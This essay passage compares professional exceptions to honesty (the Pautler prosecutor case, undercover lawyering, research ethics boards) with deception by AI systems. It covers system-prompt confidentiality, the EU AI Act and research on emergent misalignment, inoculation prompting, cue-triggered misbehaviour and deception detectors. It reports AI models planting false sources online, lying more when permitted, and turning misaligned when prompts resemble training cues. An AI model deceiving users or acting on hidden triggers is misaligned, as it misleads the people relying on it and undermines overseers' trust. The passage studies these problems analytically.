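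Neal said he would surrender but wanted a lawyer first. Mark Pautler, a senior prosecutor at the scene, called the office of a lawyer Neal named and found the number disconnected. According to the disciplinary panel's decision, *People v. Pautler* (2001), Pautler did not intend to call anyone else, because he thought any defense lawyer would tell Neal to stop talking. The deputies worried that Neal was bright enough to see through a police officer pretending to be a lawyer, so Pautler offered to pose as one himself. His boss had reservations but left the decision to him.

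The deputy introduced Pautler as "Mark Palmer", a public defender. Neal asked for a cell to himself, cigarettes, and his lawyer's presence when he surrendered. Pautler said he would be there, and Neal gave himself up peacefully. Pautler never told the truth to Neal or to the real public defender, James Aber, who found out two weeks later when he recognized Pautler's voice on the tapes. Aber had trouble winning Neal's trust after telling him that Mark Palmer didn't exist. Neal eventually dismissed him, represented himself and was sentenced to death, though the two sides disagreed about whether the trick was the reason.

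The panel found that Pautler had broken Rule 8.4(c) and Rule 4.3, which requires lawyers to correct an unrepresented person's misunderstanding of their role. In the Colorado Supreme Court's *In the Matter of Pautler* (2002), the judges upheld both findings and rejected three defenses:

- Pautler asked for an exception where the public is in imminent danger, and cited a prosecutor who had falsely promised not to charge a kidnapper holding a gun to a hostage's head. The judges replied that the other prosecutor had no feasible alternative, while Pautler could have called a public defender or tried to persuade Neal to wait for one until after he surrendered.
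- He pointed out that criminal law excuses people who act under duress or choose the lesser evil. The judges said that his situation came close to neither.
- He was also a peace officer, entitled to shoot a dangerous felon who fled, and argued that it would be absurd to punish him for using a trick instead. The judges held that his duties as a lawyer came first, whatever else he was doing.

The opinion uses absolute language, but the judges still applied a necessity test. They compared Pautler with someone who had no honest option and found that he had one. A footnote leaves open whether some other emergency might justify an exception. Philadelphia's chief prosecutor, Larry Krasner, came closer to such an emergency in 2019, when he promised leniency to a gunman during a standoff and later told the public that he had lied to the man. Fordham Law News noted that it remained to be seen how the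 courts would treat that promise.

Pautler did not call a real lawyer for Neal because he feared that Neal would then make the wrong choice, much as the doctor in the Montgomery case withheld information for fear that mothers would choose a caesarean. Pautler's fear was reasonable, since Aber testified that a lawyer could properly advise silence. But Aber also said that a defender's main job that night would have been to talk Neal into surrendering.

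Pautler received a three-month suspension, to be served only if he broke the terms of a year's probation. The judges accepted that he wanted only to protect the public, and rejected the panel's finding that he had also hoped for an advantage at trial. They counted his silence after the arrest against him because, even if the emergency had excused the lie, the emergency ended once Neal was in custody.

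Panel member Linda Kato dissented in *People v. Pautler*. She agreed that Pautler had broken the rules but thought the penalty too harsh, since public censure had been the most severe penalty in the few earlier cases where a lawyer had a good motive. She would have favored censure too if Pautler had promptly told the public defender about the deception and accepted that the rules bound him even that night. Because he had done neither, she favored a minimal suspension, put on hold during a shorter probation. She also noted that an expert witness called by the prosecution had said Pautler could have told a police officer to pose as the defender without committing an ethical violation. Neal would have been deceived in the same way, with at least as great a risk that he would notice.

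Her point shows that the rule protects other lawyers and their clients, because the next suspect who asks for a public defender has to believe that the person on the phone is one. It does little for the current suspect, whom the police may trick in many ways. The economists' ban on lying to participants works similarly.

### Exceptions for undercover work

If Rule 8.4(c) is read strictly, so that no lawyer may be involved in deceit, ordinary undercover investigators have to work without legal advice. Housing officials send testers posing as tenants to catch landlords who discriminate, and a government lawyer often supervises the testers. The Federal Trade Commission has investigators pose as consumers, according to *Lawful Investigative Activities*, an article from the National Association of Attorneys General.

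Oregon ran into this problem first. Its Supreme Court disciplined a lawyer named Gatti for lying about who he was to investigate a medical review company, and refused to make an exception for private or government lawyers. Todd, who calls Colorado's position the "most unyielding", reports that Oregon then changed its rules to protect lawyers who advise on or supervise lawful undercover work. According to the New York City Bar Association's *Regulating Lawyer Supervision of Undercover Investigations* (2019), Oregon now forbids only deception that reflects badly on a lawyer's fitness to practice. A state law, Oregon Revised Statutes' *Advice on conducting covert operations; participation in covert operations* (2011), also lets certain lawyers take part in covert government operations themselves.

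Colorado followed with its Supreme Court's *Rule Change 2017(09)* (2017), which lets a lawyer "advise, direct, or supervise others" in lawful investigations. The new wording doesn't cover a lawyer who lies personally, so, as Colorado Legal Ethics' *Happy Birthday Revised 8.4(c)!* points out, the Pautler decision still stands.

This compromise keeps a lawyer's own word reliable and leaves the deception to people whose job is known to involve it. Its obvious drawback is that a lawyer can ask someone else to lie. The main limit on this is that the investigation must be lawful.

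### Secret instructions to chatbots

Companies that build a product on an AI model usually give it hidden instructions, called a system prompt. An airline might tell its assistant to use a cheerful tone, stick to travel, and not discuss a planned merger. The company has ordinary business reasons for keeping these instructions private, and its assistant is somewhat like a lawyer who has to keep a secret from the person asking questions.

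In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution that sets out how its Claude models should behave. Claude may decline to reveal a system prompt or to say which model a product is built on. But it should not actively deny being Claude, and it should basically never lie or create a false impression through technically true statements. If Claude has a confidential system prompt, it may therefore say that it can't share its instructions, but not that it has none. Claude may play a character with another name, but it must not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

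OpenAI's Model Spec takes a similar approach. Under the versions published in 2025, a model should refuse when a user tries to extract confidential instructions, and the refusal should neither confirm nor deny what they contain, like a lawyer who gives every caller the same "no comment." If the model denied having instructions, it would break the Model Spec's rule against misleading users, which covers deliberate omissions as well as false statements. But OpenAI makes that rule a default that other instructions can sometimes change, while Anthropic does not let the companies that use Claude turn off its honesty rules.

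A company would gain very little by denying that its chatbot has a system prompt. Nearly every commercial chatbot has one, so admitting this reveals nothing about the prompt's contents.

The situation that Zimmerman's lawyers faced is a harder test. Suppose a retailer tells its assistant not to discuss a fault in an electric heater, and a customer asks why hers smells of burning. The assistant could truthfully recommend cleaning off the dust. Anthropic's constitution requires Claude, whatever the company's instructions, to give basic safety information or point to emergency services when someone's life is at risk, and to tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere. This requirement is stricter than the ABA's "may" and closer to the Illinois "shall". It also covers a danger that is only possible, as Spaulding's was. OpenAI's rule against material omissions should lead to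 the same answer, since a customer who knew about the fault would unplug the heater.

### Threats made to chatbots

The opposite problem arises when the user has the secret. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had banned the killer's ChatGPT account in June 2025, after its automated systems flagged conversations about gun violence. About a dozen employees had discussed the case, and some wanted to tell the police. The company decided that the case did not meet its standard for contacting them, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others.

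The ABA removed the word "imminent" from its own confidentiality exception. Dropping it might not have changed the outcome, because a lawyer must still believe the harm is reasonably certain, and violent conversations rarely justify that belief. But a standard that requires imminence is a poor fit for someone who plans an attack over eight months.

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's representatives, and the company changed its policy. It said it would now consider a referral even if a user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. It also said it would have reported this account under the new criteria. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized to the town in April. Families have sued, arguing that the company should have warned the police.

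Their lawsuits raise a question that American courts have faced with therapists. In *Tarasoff* (1976), a patient had told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted campus police, who let the man go. Nobody warned the woman, and he killed her. California's Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a patient's intended victim. The comparison is imperfect because a chatbot company has no patient and often no named victim.

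American federal law requires online companies to report child sexual abuse material they find. It imposes no general duty to report threats of violence, but it lets many of these companies tell the authorities about an emergency. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to report suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety, though it is unsettled how far this covers a private conversation with a chatbot.

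People who oppose a duty to report worry about false alarms. Suppose a company has a billion users, of whom one in ten million will attack someone this year, and its software catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging one innocent user in 10,000. It will flag 90 attackers and about 100,000 innocent users, or about 1,100 for each attacker. Human reviewers can remove most of these, but the police would still sometimes visit novelists, angry teenagers and people with violent intrusive thoughts. Some of them would stop telling a chatbot things that they had told nobody else, which is the argument Judge Gale made about clients.

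Altman argued in July 2025 that conversations with ChatGPT should have legal protection like those with a therapist or lawyer. But in February 2026 a federal judge in New York, Jed Rakoff, ruled that a fraud defendant's exchanges with Claude were not privileged, partly because Claude is not a lawyer. Even full privilege would not protect every conversation, since lawyers may break confidentiality when a life is at risk.

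Lawyers learn their clients' secrets without looking for them, whereas a company that had to find every threat would have to search everyone's conversations. That is a strong objection to a duty to detect threats, but a much weaker one to a duty to report threats that employees have already read and judged serious. A reporting duty modeled on Illinois's rule would have applied to Tumbler Ridge only if its threshold were lower than "reasonably certain". OpenAI's staff had read the conversations, but the company's only response was to close the killer's account, and the killer opened another one.

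## Which of these safeguards carry over to AI systems

The table compares the nine cases on the eight safeguards. "Present" means the safeguard worked, "failed" means people relied on it and it didn't work, and "absent" means nobody provided it. A dash means the question didn't arise or the published accounts don't cover it. The placebo row describes doctors who passed off placebos as medicine, not the trials in which patients were told they were getting placebos.

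| Case | Necessity | Consent in advance | Outside review | Limit on harm | Time limit | Disclosure afterwards | Independent holder of the truth | Personal sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milgram | Present | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Failed | Absent | Absent |
| Suicide notes | Present | Absent | — | Present | Present | Failed | Absent | — |
| Facebook | Absent | Failed | Failed | Absent | Present | Absent | Absent | Absent |
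| Zurich and Reddit | Failed | Absent | Failed | Failed | Present | Failed | Absent | Present |
| Placebos | Failed | Failed | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Montgomery | Failed | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Re A | Present | Absent | Failed | Failed | Absent | Present | Failed | Absent |
| CAST | Present | Present | Present | Present | Present | Present | Present | — |
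| Lake Pleasant | Present | Absent | Absent | Present | Absent | Absent | Absent | Present |

A single word oversimplifies some of these cases. In *Re A*, hiding the hormones was probably necessary in 2020 but much less clearly so by 2023. In the Lake Pleasant case, the sanction was a prosecution that the judge dismissed.

In every case somebody thought that openness would defeat a worthwhile aim, and usually that person was the one who wanted to keep the secret. The cases differ most in whether people knew that something was being kept from them. The heart patients in CAST knew that their pills might be placebos, and Alicia Hauck's father knew that nobody had told him where she was. People who know this can ask someone else, hire a lawyer or refuse to take part. Milgram's volunteers, the Reddit users and A had no reason to do so, because they thought they already had the facts. People who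 have been deceived depend on others to protect them, yet most of the gaps in the table are in cases where people were misled without agreeing to it.

Whether people agreed to be kept uninformed matters separately. The CAST patients had agreed not to know which treatment they were getting. Hauck's father had made no such agreement, and the lawyers kept silent toward him solely because of their duty to their client.

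An AI system can fall on either side of both lines. If an assistant says it can't share its instructions, the user at least learns that it has some. If it poses as a trauma counselor, she doesn't know she is being deceived and hasn't agreed to it.

### Necessity and consent

A chatbot company could test whether deception is necessary much more easily than Milgram could. It could compare honest and misleading versions of its product within days, using volunteers who had agreed to some deception.

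But the company would also choose the aim that the deception is meant to serve, and it might profit if deception were found necessary. *Should My Agent Lie for Me?* (Sarkadi, Mei and Awad, 2023) cites an experiment by Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues in which bots were better at getting people to cooperate when they hid that they were bots. A company that sells negotiating software could point to this result and say, truthfully, that honesty would work less well. The necessity test would then protect nobody unless someone with no stake in the product decided whether the aim is worth pursuing, and for whom.

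When a model deceives people without being told to, nobody has applied the test beforehand, though investigators can apply it later. The OpenAI model that tried to plant its own sources on the internet had the obvious honest alternative of reporting that it had found no sources.

Letting the model apply the test itself would be a mistake. William Spence, the surgeon who kept quiet about the risk of paralysis, and Mark Pautler, the prosecutor who posed as a defense lawyer, both convinced themselves that the truth would do harm. Each man's decision affected one person, but a model that reasoned the same way would probably do so wherever the same situation came up.

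Consent works best when the person who will be misled asks for the deception. Suppose a woman who worries about online fraud tells her AI assistant to send her fake scam messages at unannounced times over the next month. She knows what the deception is about and when it ends, and she can call it off. This authorised deception seems harmless, and the same goes for a detective game in which the characters lie.

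Meaningful consent to deception is much harder to get for a general-purpose assistant. People ask the same product about their homework, their lease and a lump in their neck, so a warning that it may sometimes mislead them would cast doubt on every answer. The user's consent also doesn't cover third parties. If an AI agent negotiates a used car purchase for its user, the seller hasn't agreed to be deceived.

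Users also cannot consent to deception that the developer did not plan and cannot describe. Accepting that a chatbot makes mistakes does not mean agreeing to let it conceal them.

### Outside review and limits on harm

A committee could hardly have foreseen every identity that the Zurich accounts would invent, but reviewers who could run the system wouldn't have needed to. They could have had the model write a thousand comments without posting them, and some of the invented identities would probably have turned up. Reviewers can't watch a psychologist's experiment before it happens, so this is a real advantage over reviewing human professionals, leaving aside how many such reviews a committee could manage.

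Review works only if the tests resemble real use and the company releases the system that the reviewers tested. The second condition can fail, as when the Zurich researchers changed their method after review. There is also growing evidence that a model can behave well in standard tests and badly when a prompt contains a particular cue.

Limits on harm from AI have to cover the total harm as well as the risk to each person, because one system can reach millions of people. In research, "minimal risk" limits only the risk to each participant. Suppose a reassuring but misleading answer about symptoms seriously harms one person in 10,000. A doctor who gives such answers to 2,000 patients will probably harm no one. A company whose chatbot gives them in 10 million conversations will harm about 1,000 people, though the risk to each is the same.

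Scale could also make harm easier to find, since a chatbot company has far more users than the hundreds of patients in each group that the CAST board compared. But the company mostly knows whether users liked an answer, and rarely learns whether they later got sick.

A limit on harm is one of the few safeguards that work the same way whether or not anyone intended the deception. A developer can require a person's approval before a model publishes files, spends money or contacts strangers. For example, a model that can't upload anything without approval can't plant a false source on its own.

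### Whether a licence to deceive stays narrow

Professional exceptions to honesty rely on people being able to keep their roles apart. A psychologist who gives volunteers a cover story can still be expected to tell her students the truth. Developers can't assume that a model they train to mislead people in one setting will be honest in others.

The worry comes from a finding called emergent misalignment. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without warning the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

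*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training a model on wrong answers also makes it less honest. The researchers trained Llama 3.1, a small open model, on wrong answers in programming, mathematics or medicine. They then compared its answers to plain questions with its answers under pressure, for instance when selling a product it had reason to think was unsafe. On one set of questions, its honesty score was 56.9 after training on correct mathematics and 34.3 after training on wrong mathematics. For medicine, the scores were 55.1 and 38.0. In another small model, mixing 1% of bad medical answers into ordinary training data cut the honesty score by a quarter.

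The pattern wasn't uniform. On a different test, the Llama model trained with 5% bad data deceived less often (21.1%) than the one trained with none (25.7%). The models were also fairly small and had learned wrong answers rather than an authorised kind of lie.

Researchers have tried to limit the spread of bad behavior by describing it as expected during training. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) add to the training examples an instruction that asks for the unwanted behavior, then remove the instruction when they test the model. In a simple demonstration, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training instruction was "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. Because the instruction already accounted for the Spanish, training changed the model's general habits less.

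The same method worked on insecure code. Training under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost eliminated the wider misbehavior, though the models still wrote insecure code. An instruction that mentioned the subtle errors in the code also worked, but a very similar one that didn't mention them failed. A separate paper with the same short title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), reports that the more strongly an instruction brings out the bad behavior before training, the less of it remains afterwards.

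Dubiński and colleagues then showed where the protection runs out. One of their experiments comes close to giving a model a professional's limited permission to deceive:

1. They instructed GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions with obviously incorrect answers and to handle "every other input truthfully and helpfully".
2. They kept 6,000 trivia questions with confident wrong answers and trained the model on them, with the same instruction attached.
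3. They asked it eight open questions that had nothing to do with trivia, such as how to make a quick buck, and had other models judge whether the answers were harmful or hostile.

After training, the model appeared well behaved when the instruction was absent. When the instruction was present, 11.6% of the model's answers were misaligned, or 21.6% if a different model had written the wrong answers used in training. The instruction allowed lies about trivia but required truthfulness about everything else, so the misaligned answers went beyond what it permitted.

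Wording similar to that used in training can also bring the misaligned behavior back. When a different model had written the training answers, even a prompt describing GPT-4.1 as answering trivia questions correctly led to some misaligned replies. In another experiment, the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a class. GPT-4.1 seemed unaffected afterwards, but when the researchers told it that their unrelated questions were also for a class, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o.

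In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to build a stronger boundary. They invented a word for a special mode and trained a 120-billion-parameter model on about 300 million tokens (roughly, words) of documents about the mode. In one document, an AI tells someone with jaw pain and a heavy left arm to rest and take ibuprofen, and a researcher notes that this is dangerous and happens only in the special mode. The team then trained the model to give risky advice while telling it that it was in that mode.

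Outside the mode, the model gave risky advice in 21% of test answers, compared with 49% for a model that had the same instructions but had never read the documents. On broader tests of misbehavior, the figures were 17% and 41%. Despite the large improvement, this is still far too much bad advice for a product. The method did not work reliably on a smaller and a larger model from the same family, and prompts that resembled the training brought the behavior back. Ordinary inoculation prompting did at least as well.

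Describing deception as permitted during training may keep it from spreading, but giving a model the same permission once it is in use seems to make it deceive more. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), AI agents playing a game about shared resources announced what they would do next. Their announcements were false 44% of the time without permission to lie and 65% of the time with it.

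Some evidence is reassuring. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports that training models to favor a company did not significantly increase their deception, and that training them for honesty reduced it. It also reports that models that readily deceive when instructed to don't necessarily deceive when they only have an incentive. The study covered only a few open models, but it suggests that testers should examine instructed deception separately from deception that nobody requested.

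The safest conclusion is that developers should train models to be honest and put any authorised deception in the instructions for a particular product. Even then, ordinary training can reward dishonesty by accident. Hu and colleagues simulated users giving feedback and found that the model became noticeably less honest when just 10% of them had biased views.

Keeping permission to deceive in the instructions also makes a time limit practical. In *Re A*, the people who had to end the secrecy preferred to continue it. A company can set a deceptive instruction to expire on a fixed date unless somebody renews it, so the deception ends without anyone having to decide to stop it. Training is harder to reverse. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest conversation. The model passed the standard tests afterwards, but it still gave misaligned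 answers to prompts resembling the code about ten times as often as to ordinary prompts. The rate was only 0.4%, though a popular chatbot could give many people misaligned answers quickly at that rate.

### Logs, monitors and people who answer for the result

When an instruction to deceive expires, the user still holds the false belief, so someone has to correct it. This should be easier with AI than it was for Milgram. A company usually has a record of exactly what its chatbot told each person, so it can correct the specific false claims, which has worked better in experiments than a general confession. It can also make the correction in the conversation itself, where people are more likely to see it than if the company emails them a link.

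The main objection to notifying people that an AI deceived them is privacy. A company can do this only if it keeps their conversations and knows whose they are, and those conversations may include things they have told nobody else. Users who delete their history could not be notified. Criminals who run an open model on their own computers may keep no records, and wouldn't contact their victims anyway.

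Logs are also less useful when nobody knows a deception took place, because a reader has to find out independently that the recorded words were false.

Oversight by an independent body that knows the truth, such as the monitoring board in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), would carry over well to deception that a company authorises. The company could give the body the hidden instructions, the logs and the power to stop the product. This would work only if the company can't overrule the body or choose what it sees. The safeguard would be harder to apply when a model deceives people on its own, because there may be no one who knows the truth from the start, and the body would need a way of detecting lies.

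Researchers are working on detectors for deception by AI systems, but these are hard to test. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes one reason. Testers need examples in which they know a model is deceiving someone, and the obvious way to get them is to train a model to lie. That may teach the model a simple reflex, and a detector that recognises the reflex could miss a deception that a model worked out for itself.

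Personal sanctions need the most adaptation. Colorado's judges could threaten to suspend Pautler's licence, a threat meant to influence other lawyers in his position. Retraining or withdrawing a model is more like recalling a faulty drug than striking off a doctor, so a person has to be accountable for the decision to release the model.

That person may be hard to identify. Hundreds of people may contribute to a model, and none of them may have chosen the behavior that caused the harm. The defendant in the Montgomery case was an organization, the health board, rather than the obstetrician. The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach, putting duties on the "provider", who develops an AI system and markets it, and the "deployer", who uses it professionally. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain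 that employees who act on their company's instructions don't count as deployers.

The best argument for holding a named individual responsible, as well as the company, is that a company can pay a fine without anyone in it fearing for their career. Whoever approves a deceptive use of an AI system could sign for it, as a lead researcher signs an application to an ethics committee. The company might pick a junior employee to take the blame, so the signature would help only if the person signing has the authority to refuse.

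Public opinion may not provide the missing pressure. Sarkadi and colleagues found that people blamed the beneficiary of a deception slightly less when an AI carried it out than when a human did, by about half a point on a 0-to-10 scale.

### What people accept, and whether AI should meet a higher standard

That result comes from a survey of 424 Americans, who read five stories about deception by a secretary, a marketing expert, a lawyer, a drug company spokesperson and a government spokesperson. Some participants read about human deceivers and others about AI ones. In one story, a marketing machine never states anything false but exploits many people's mistaken belief that a quarter is more than a third.

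People judged deception by the AI and by the human almost identically, with average ratings of moral permissibility differing by 0.02 points out of 10. It also made no detectable difference whether the participant was the person deceived, the person who benefited or neither. This is surprising enough to raise doubts about how carefully people read the stories. Only 424 of the 810 people recruited finished the survey and passed its attention checks. The researchers did not compare the five roles, so the survey can't show whether people would accept a misleading lawyer more readily than a misleading spokesperson.

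In a 2024 study, Andres Rosero and colleagues asked 498 people about deception by robots in three jobs. A care robot told a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her late husband would be home soon, a cleaning robot secretly filmed a visitor, and a shop robot pretended to be in pain. People were most willing to accept the lie to the woman with Alzheimer's, usually because it spared her feelings, and they disapproved most of the hidden filming. They seem to have cared about whom the deception served, which also matters in court rulings and ethics codes.

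Some philosophers think what is acceptable in a person may be wrong in a machine. *Truthful AI* (2021), by Owain Evans, the philosopher Adam Bales and colleagues, proposed a stricter standard for AI systems than for people. An AI would break it by making a statement it should have been able to recognise as very likely false, whether or not anyone could prove an intention to deceive. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, written mainly by the philosopher Amanda Askell, rules out even the white lies most people tell, such as praising an unwanted present. This is partly because Claude talks to so many people that a lie which seems kind in one conversation can damage trust in all the others.

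Sarkadi and colleagues summarise several replies. Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell argue that a good machine would sometimes need to deceive, and should learn to tell helpful purposes from malicious ones, as people do. John Danaher thinks that some robot deception is harmless and that the kind to worry about is betrayal. Other research suggests that well-meant lies make people trust the liar's goodwill more but the liar's integrity less, so both sides can find support in it.

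Companion chatbots express sympathy they may not feel. Bakir and McStay (2024), in *Is Deception in Emulated Empathy Innately Bad?*, accept some deception by these systems, but not deception that breaches a system's loyalty to its user. They also point out that whether such deception is acceptable depends on the moral theory applied. A strict believer in rules would condemn any deception by an AI companion, while a utilitarian would ask whether it did more good than harm.

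The strongest reply to the argument from scale is that scale also multiplies benefits, since a comforting lie that helps one widow could help a million if a chatbot told it. But those million cases wouldn't be independent. Doctors who mislead patients make different mistakes, and a patient can ask another doctor. If a developer is wrong about when a lie helps, its chatbot will make the same mistake with everyone, and many users will have no second opinion. The stricter standard therefore seems right for what an assistant tells people who rely on it, but this is no reason to forbid games, fiction or fake scam messages that a user requested.

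### The rules in force in the European Union

The AI Act deals with deception in two places. One is Article 5, which contains the ban on manipulative and deceptive techniques discussed earlier with the Facebook study. According to *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, the ban applies only if the techniques noticeably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead to a choice that is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Techniques that distort people's behavior can count even if that was not the objective, which avoids some of the difficulty of proving what a machine intended.

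The ban covers companies that use a system as well as those that build it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to another article in the series.

Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since August 2, 2026, covers one false belief, that an AI is a human. Companies must design AI systems that interact with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. An amending law published that July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. It did not postpone this duty. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of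 turnover, and national authorities will do most of the enforcement.

The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, but they address several questions that the nine cases raise. Under them, a notice that appears only in the terms and conditions isn't enough, so Facebook's defense would fail. An AI agent must disclose that it is an AI and whom it is acting for. A system must also disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks or seems likely to be confused about it.

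One exception applies when it is obvious that the system is an AI. The Commission reads this narrowly, and a robotic pet that closely resembles a real animal doesn't qualify. The other exception covers systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime, such as the Commission's example of an "AI-undercover agent". That law must specify the purposes and provide safeguards, which resembles the compromise that Oregon and Colorado reached for lawyers who supervise undercover work.

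Neither exception covers deceiving someone for her own good. A company that sold a chatbot that let a woman with dementia believe she was talking to her husband would probably break Article 50, even if the conversations comforted her. Under the guidelines, systems that deal with vulnerable people or encourage emotional attachment should also remind users repeatedly that they are talking to an AI.

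A chatbot that discloses that it is an AI and then plays down a user's symptoms satisfies Article 50. It breaks Article 5 only if it meets all of that article's conditions, including likely significant harm. For deception that neither article prohibits, people have to rely on older consumer law, which prohibits misleading omissions about a product's main characteristics but wasn't written for medical conversations.

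The EU AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research. The Commission's example is a study of whether people can tell an AI voice from a human one, in which researchers needn't tell participants that they are talking to a machine. A team inside the EU that repeated the Zurich experiment could try to rely on this exclusion, though it might have to argue about whether a commercial model such as GPT-4o was "specifically developed" for research. The Commission adds that research ethics standards still apply. An ethics committee would therefore decide whether to allow the deception, though the committee in Zurich could only advise.

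## Whether ethics review could approve deceptive uses of AI

The ethics committee in Zurich could only advise the researchers who put AI accounts on Reddit, and most companies don't have to consult a committee. A government could close both gaps by requiring companies to get permission from a board, like those that review American research, before letting an AI system deceive people. Whether this could work depends largely on what the board has to approve, which might be each conversation, each product or a whole class of uses.

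### What a board does with one study

An American institutional review board has at least five members from varied backgrounds. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, describes how a study passes through one:

1. The researcher submits a detailed plan, called a protocol, with the consent form and other documents.
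2. Someone other than the researcher decides whether the study is exempt from review, as many harmless studies are.
3. If the study poses no more than minimal risk and fits a listed category, one experienced member can review it alone. This is expedited review.
4. Riskier studies go to a meeting of the full board, where a majority of members must be present, including at least one nonscientist.
5. The reviewers check that the plan minimises risks, selects people fairly and tells them enough to decide. A deceptive study must also meet the conditions for altering consent. The board then approves the study, asks for changes or refuses.
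6. The researcher must clear later changes with the board, which looks at riskier studies again at least once a year.

These boards can block a study, which Zurich's committee could not, because nobody else at the institution can overrule a refusal. But a board judges a plan and relies mainly on the researcher to report what happens next. Ten of the 11 boards that GAO questioned said they would visit a research site, or ask their institution to, if they had cause for concern.

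### Capacity, waiting times and cost

In April 2021, about 2,300 boards at 1,780 organisations were reviewing federally regulated research. In its analysis of the revised Common Rule (Federal Register, 2017), the government estimated that the boards did 675,390 reviews a year, of which 324,187 were first reviews and the rest renewals. The boards had about 32,500 voting members.

The reported number of reviews is probably too high. It comes from counts that boards send to a federal registry, and GAO later found 96 organisations that had entered the same figure for each of their boards. One had entered the combined total for its eight boards eight times.

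At accredited American universities in 2021, the median wait after a complete application was 43.5 days for full-board approval, 22 for expedited approval and 12 for a decision that a study was exempt, according to AAHRPP (2022), the accrediting body. Indiana University's *IU HRPP Quarterly Report* gives the 2022 medians as 42, 18 and 10 days. Some places are much slower. At the Icahn School of Medicine in New York, a first review by the full board averaged 77 days in 2024, up from 59 the year before, according to its *ISMMS 2024 Annual Dashboard Report*. Commercial boards tend to be faster, and two of them told GAO that final approval took about three weeks.

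New boards start slowly. *A Rare Opportunity* (2019) describes a federal board set up to review studies on behalf of many institutions. The board approved 50 protocols in its first three years, taking an average of about 93 days for each.

The Federal Register's figures imply that a full first review takes the board and its staff nearly 12 hours, and the researchers almost 14. At 2015 wages, doubled to cover benefits and overheads, that costs about $1,000 for each group. An expedited review costs about half as much. The hours come from a 1998 survey, so they are a rough guide.

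Boards cope partly by sending few studies to the full board. At the University of Colorado Colorado Springs, 61% of reviews in fiscal year 2025 were exemptions, 27% were expedited and 2% went to the full board (UCCS, *IRB Data for Fiscal Year 2025*, 2025).

### How often boards disagree

In 2006 Lee Green and colleagues reported on seeking approval for the same observational study at 43 Department of Veterans Affairs clinics. One site exempted it from review, ten gave it expedited review, 31 sent it to the full board, and one rejected it as too risky. The approvals took about 4,680 hours of staff time.

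Boards also disagree about what counts as minimal risk, and the Common Rule doesn't allow deception above that level. In a 2004 survey by Seema Shah and colleagues, 188 board chairs rated the risk of procedures used in research on children. For an allergy skin test, 23% chose minimal risk, 43% a minor increase over minimal risk and 27% more than a minor increase. If chairs differ this much about a familiar medical test, they will probably differ at least as much about a chatbot that pretends to miss a lonely user.

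In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office reported that it had sent three commercial ethics boards a proposed study of a fictitious medical device. One board approved the study and later closed.

It is hard to say which boards get decisions right, because the agencies that oversee them have never measured how well the boards protect people. Since GAO's report, the health department has consulted experts about possible measures, but GAO notes that it has adopted no new ones. Berry, Khodyakov and colleagues (2019) report in *Profile of Institutional Review Board Characteristics Prior to the 2019 Implementation* that board members are very satisfied with their work, though members are not neutral judges of it.

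Federal supervision is also limited. From 2010 to 2021 the Office for Human Research Protections, which enforces the Common Rule for the health department, completed about seven inspections a year. In 2025 the government dismissed the office's director and dissolved its advisory committee (Defino, 2025, *Rising Above Fear, Rutgers HRPP Trainer Rallies for OHRP*).

### The arithmetic for chatbots

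By July 2025, people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day. At ten messages per conversation, that is 250 million conversations a day, or about 91 billion a year. Chatbot use has grown since then, and other companies have chatbots too, so the current total is higher.

The number of products is harder to estimate. OpenAI lets people build versions of ChatGPT with special instructions, and said in January 2024 that they had made more than 3 million in two months. The table compares several kinds of review with the 324,187 first reviews that American boards do in a year. The "one in" figures and the 200 classes in it are assumptions.

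| What the boards would review | Number | Compared with first reviews now |
|---|---|---|
| Every ChatGPT conversation in a year | 91 billion | 280,000 times as many |
| One conversation in 10,000 | 9.1 million | 28 times as many |
| Every custom chatbot | 3 million | 9 times as many |
| One custom chatbot in 100 | 30,000 | 9% as many |
| 200 classes of use | 200 | 0.06% as many |

Ethics boards could not review every conversation. Even at one minute each, it would take about 520,000 people working eight hours every day, 16 times the number of voting members on all the boards. Users would also have to wait for their answers.

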